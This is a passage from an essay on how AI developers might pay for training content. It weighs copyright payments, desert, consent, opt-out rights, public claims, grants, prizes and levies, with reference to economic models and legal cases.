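Yang and Zhang also find that when material is scarce, a government that cares most about AI progress should choose a higher payment than one that cares most about consumers. The US Department of Justice argues for free training partly to protect America's lead in AI. If Yang and Zhang are right, free training could eventually slow American developers down.

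The best payment also depends on whether people can own what they make with AI. The United States has repeatedly refused copyright for AI-generated work, while some Chinese courts have granted it. In the model, more people create by hand when copyright for AI-generated work is weak. Letting AI companies train for free can therefore be the better policy even when old material is scarce, so the United States may need a payment less than China does.

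Yang and Zhang think language models are already short of existing material, while video models still have plenty. But they assume that only human-made content improves a model. Machine-written exercises have helped models with mathematics and programming, so the case for payment is probably weaker in those subjects than in news.

Farboodi and colleagues describe another way a good model could make the next one worse. As AI tools improve, people rely on them more when they write, so their work becomes more alike and less useful for training. This "curse of precision" can happen even if an AI company keeps buying new human work. In that case, paying for more articles wouldn't help much unless the payment also rewarded originality.

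### What would be fair

Many authors think AI companies took something from them without asking and owe them for it. These models can't settle that complaint, because even if free training made society richer, authors could reasonably say it was unfair to them.

One reason to pay authors is desert, the idea that people who do the work should share in what it earns. Desert and efficiency conflict most clearly over old books. Paying today for a novel written in 1990 can't encourage its author to write it, so the payment is inefficient unless it reassures people who are writing now. But the author did the work, and may deserve a share as much as someone who publishes tomorrow. One option in Lutes is to forgive past copying and charge for future copying. That makes sense for encouraging new work, but is hard on authors who have stopped writing. The volume mentions a one-time payment into a fund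 as a possible remedy.

It is also hard to say how much each author deserves. In *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, Liang and Lu (2026) propose that an AI output should infringe on a work if the model couldn't have produced it without that work. An imitation of Cormac McCarthy's *The Road* might infringe under this test even if it copied none of his sentences. They show that as the collection of training works grows, outputs eventually stop depending on any single work if very unusual works are rare enough. If unusual works are more common, some outputs may always depend on one of them.

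Liang and Lu offer this as a test of infringement, but it would be a poor test of what authors deserve. Suppose two reporters separately discover that a minister took a bribe. A model could have learned this from either article, so under the test neither reporter would have a claim, although both did the work. Market prices have the same flaw, because they depend on how easily a buyer can replace something. People who think authors should be paid what they deserve therefore have reason to doubt that a market would do so.

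Consent is a separate matter, because some people would refuse any fee. The economists in Lutes recall a dispute over Clean Flicks, a company that removed swearing and adult content from films. It bought the original DVDs, so the film companies got paid, and it said its customers wouldn't have bought the unedited versions. The court still ruled against it, holding that the owners had a right to control their films' content.

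Authors have never been able to choose which human readers learn from a published book, and AI developers can reply that the same should hold for training. But someone who posted family recipes in 2008 had no reason to expect that a company would train a commercial product on them. A right to opt out respects that person's objection better than a compulsory licence or a levy, which pays people but doesn't let them refuse. Society would lose little if few people opted out, and if many did, that would show how widely people object.

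The public has a claim too, since Congress said in 1909 that it grants copyright "not primarily for the benefit of the author" but for the public (quoted in Khan 2025, *Grand Theft AI?*). Khan, an economic historian, argues that AI training shouldn't count as piracy, although she received a notice that she could claim money from the *Bartz* settlement. American law let publishers copy foreign books freely for about a century, and she finds that weak copyright in that period increased economic progress and welfare.

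This history is less reassuring than it sounds. An American publisher who copied a British novel could rely on British readers to help pay the author, whereas nobody abroad is helping to pay a reporter to attend council meetings in Ohio.

The public has the strongest claim to knowledge it has already paid for, such as government statistics and publicly funded medical research. Charging for it would make taxpayers pay twice. An AI company that sells answers based on this knowledge also charges taxpayers for something they funded, but it can't stop anyone else from using the same material. If competition still fails to keep prices down, the public might fairly ask for a share of the profits through taxes.

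### Grants, prizes and taxes

Copyright is only one way to pay for content. A government or foundation can give a grant before the work begins, or a prize once it is finished, and then let everyone use the result for free. In 1839 the French government gave Louis Daguerre a pension in return for publishing his method of photography. Public money also helps pay for the Protein Data Bank, which Google DeepMind used to train AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

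Grants suit people who can't afford to work unpaid, but the funder has to guess which projects will be useful. Prizes avoid some of that guesswork because the judges can see the finished work, but creators have to cover their own costs until then, and most entrants never get anything back. Charging a price has the advantage that the publisher usually risks its own money and finds out whether anyone wants the article.

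Taxes discourage some useful work and spending, so raising a dollar of public money costs the economy more than a dollar. For the $60 article, public funding is better than the $30 price only if that extra cost is below about 17 cents per dollar raised. Economists' estimates vary widely, and many are higher than that. The $70 article wouldn't exist without public funding, so funding it is worthwhile if the extra cost is below about 29 cents. Governments should therefore concentrate on useful work that sales can't support, and be more cautious about replacing prices that already cover the cost.

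A tax or levy on AI companies' revenue, unlike a price for each work, gives a company no reason to leave out a useful article, because it owes the same amount whether it uses ten articles or ten million. But the tax doesn't show which articles were worth writing, and somebody still has to decide who gets the money.

Deciding whom to fund is especially risky for journalism, because politicians could reward friendly newspapers and punish those that investigate them. An independent body with a fixed budget would reduce this risk but probably not remove it. Funding is less controversial for a subject like moths. A natural history society could pay the owner of the moth site a few hundred dollars to photograph a rare species, on condition that anyone may use the pictures. That would help the site more than a $17 licence fee, and nobody would have to work out how much the pictures had improved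 a model.
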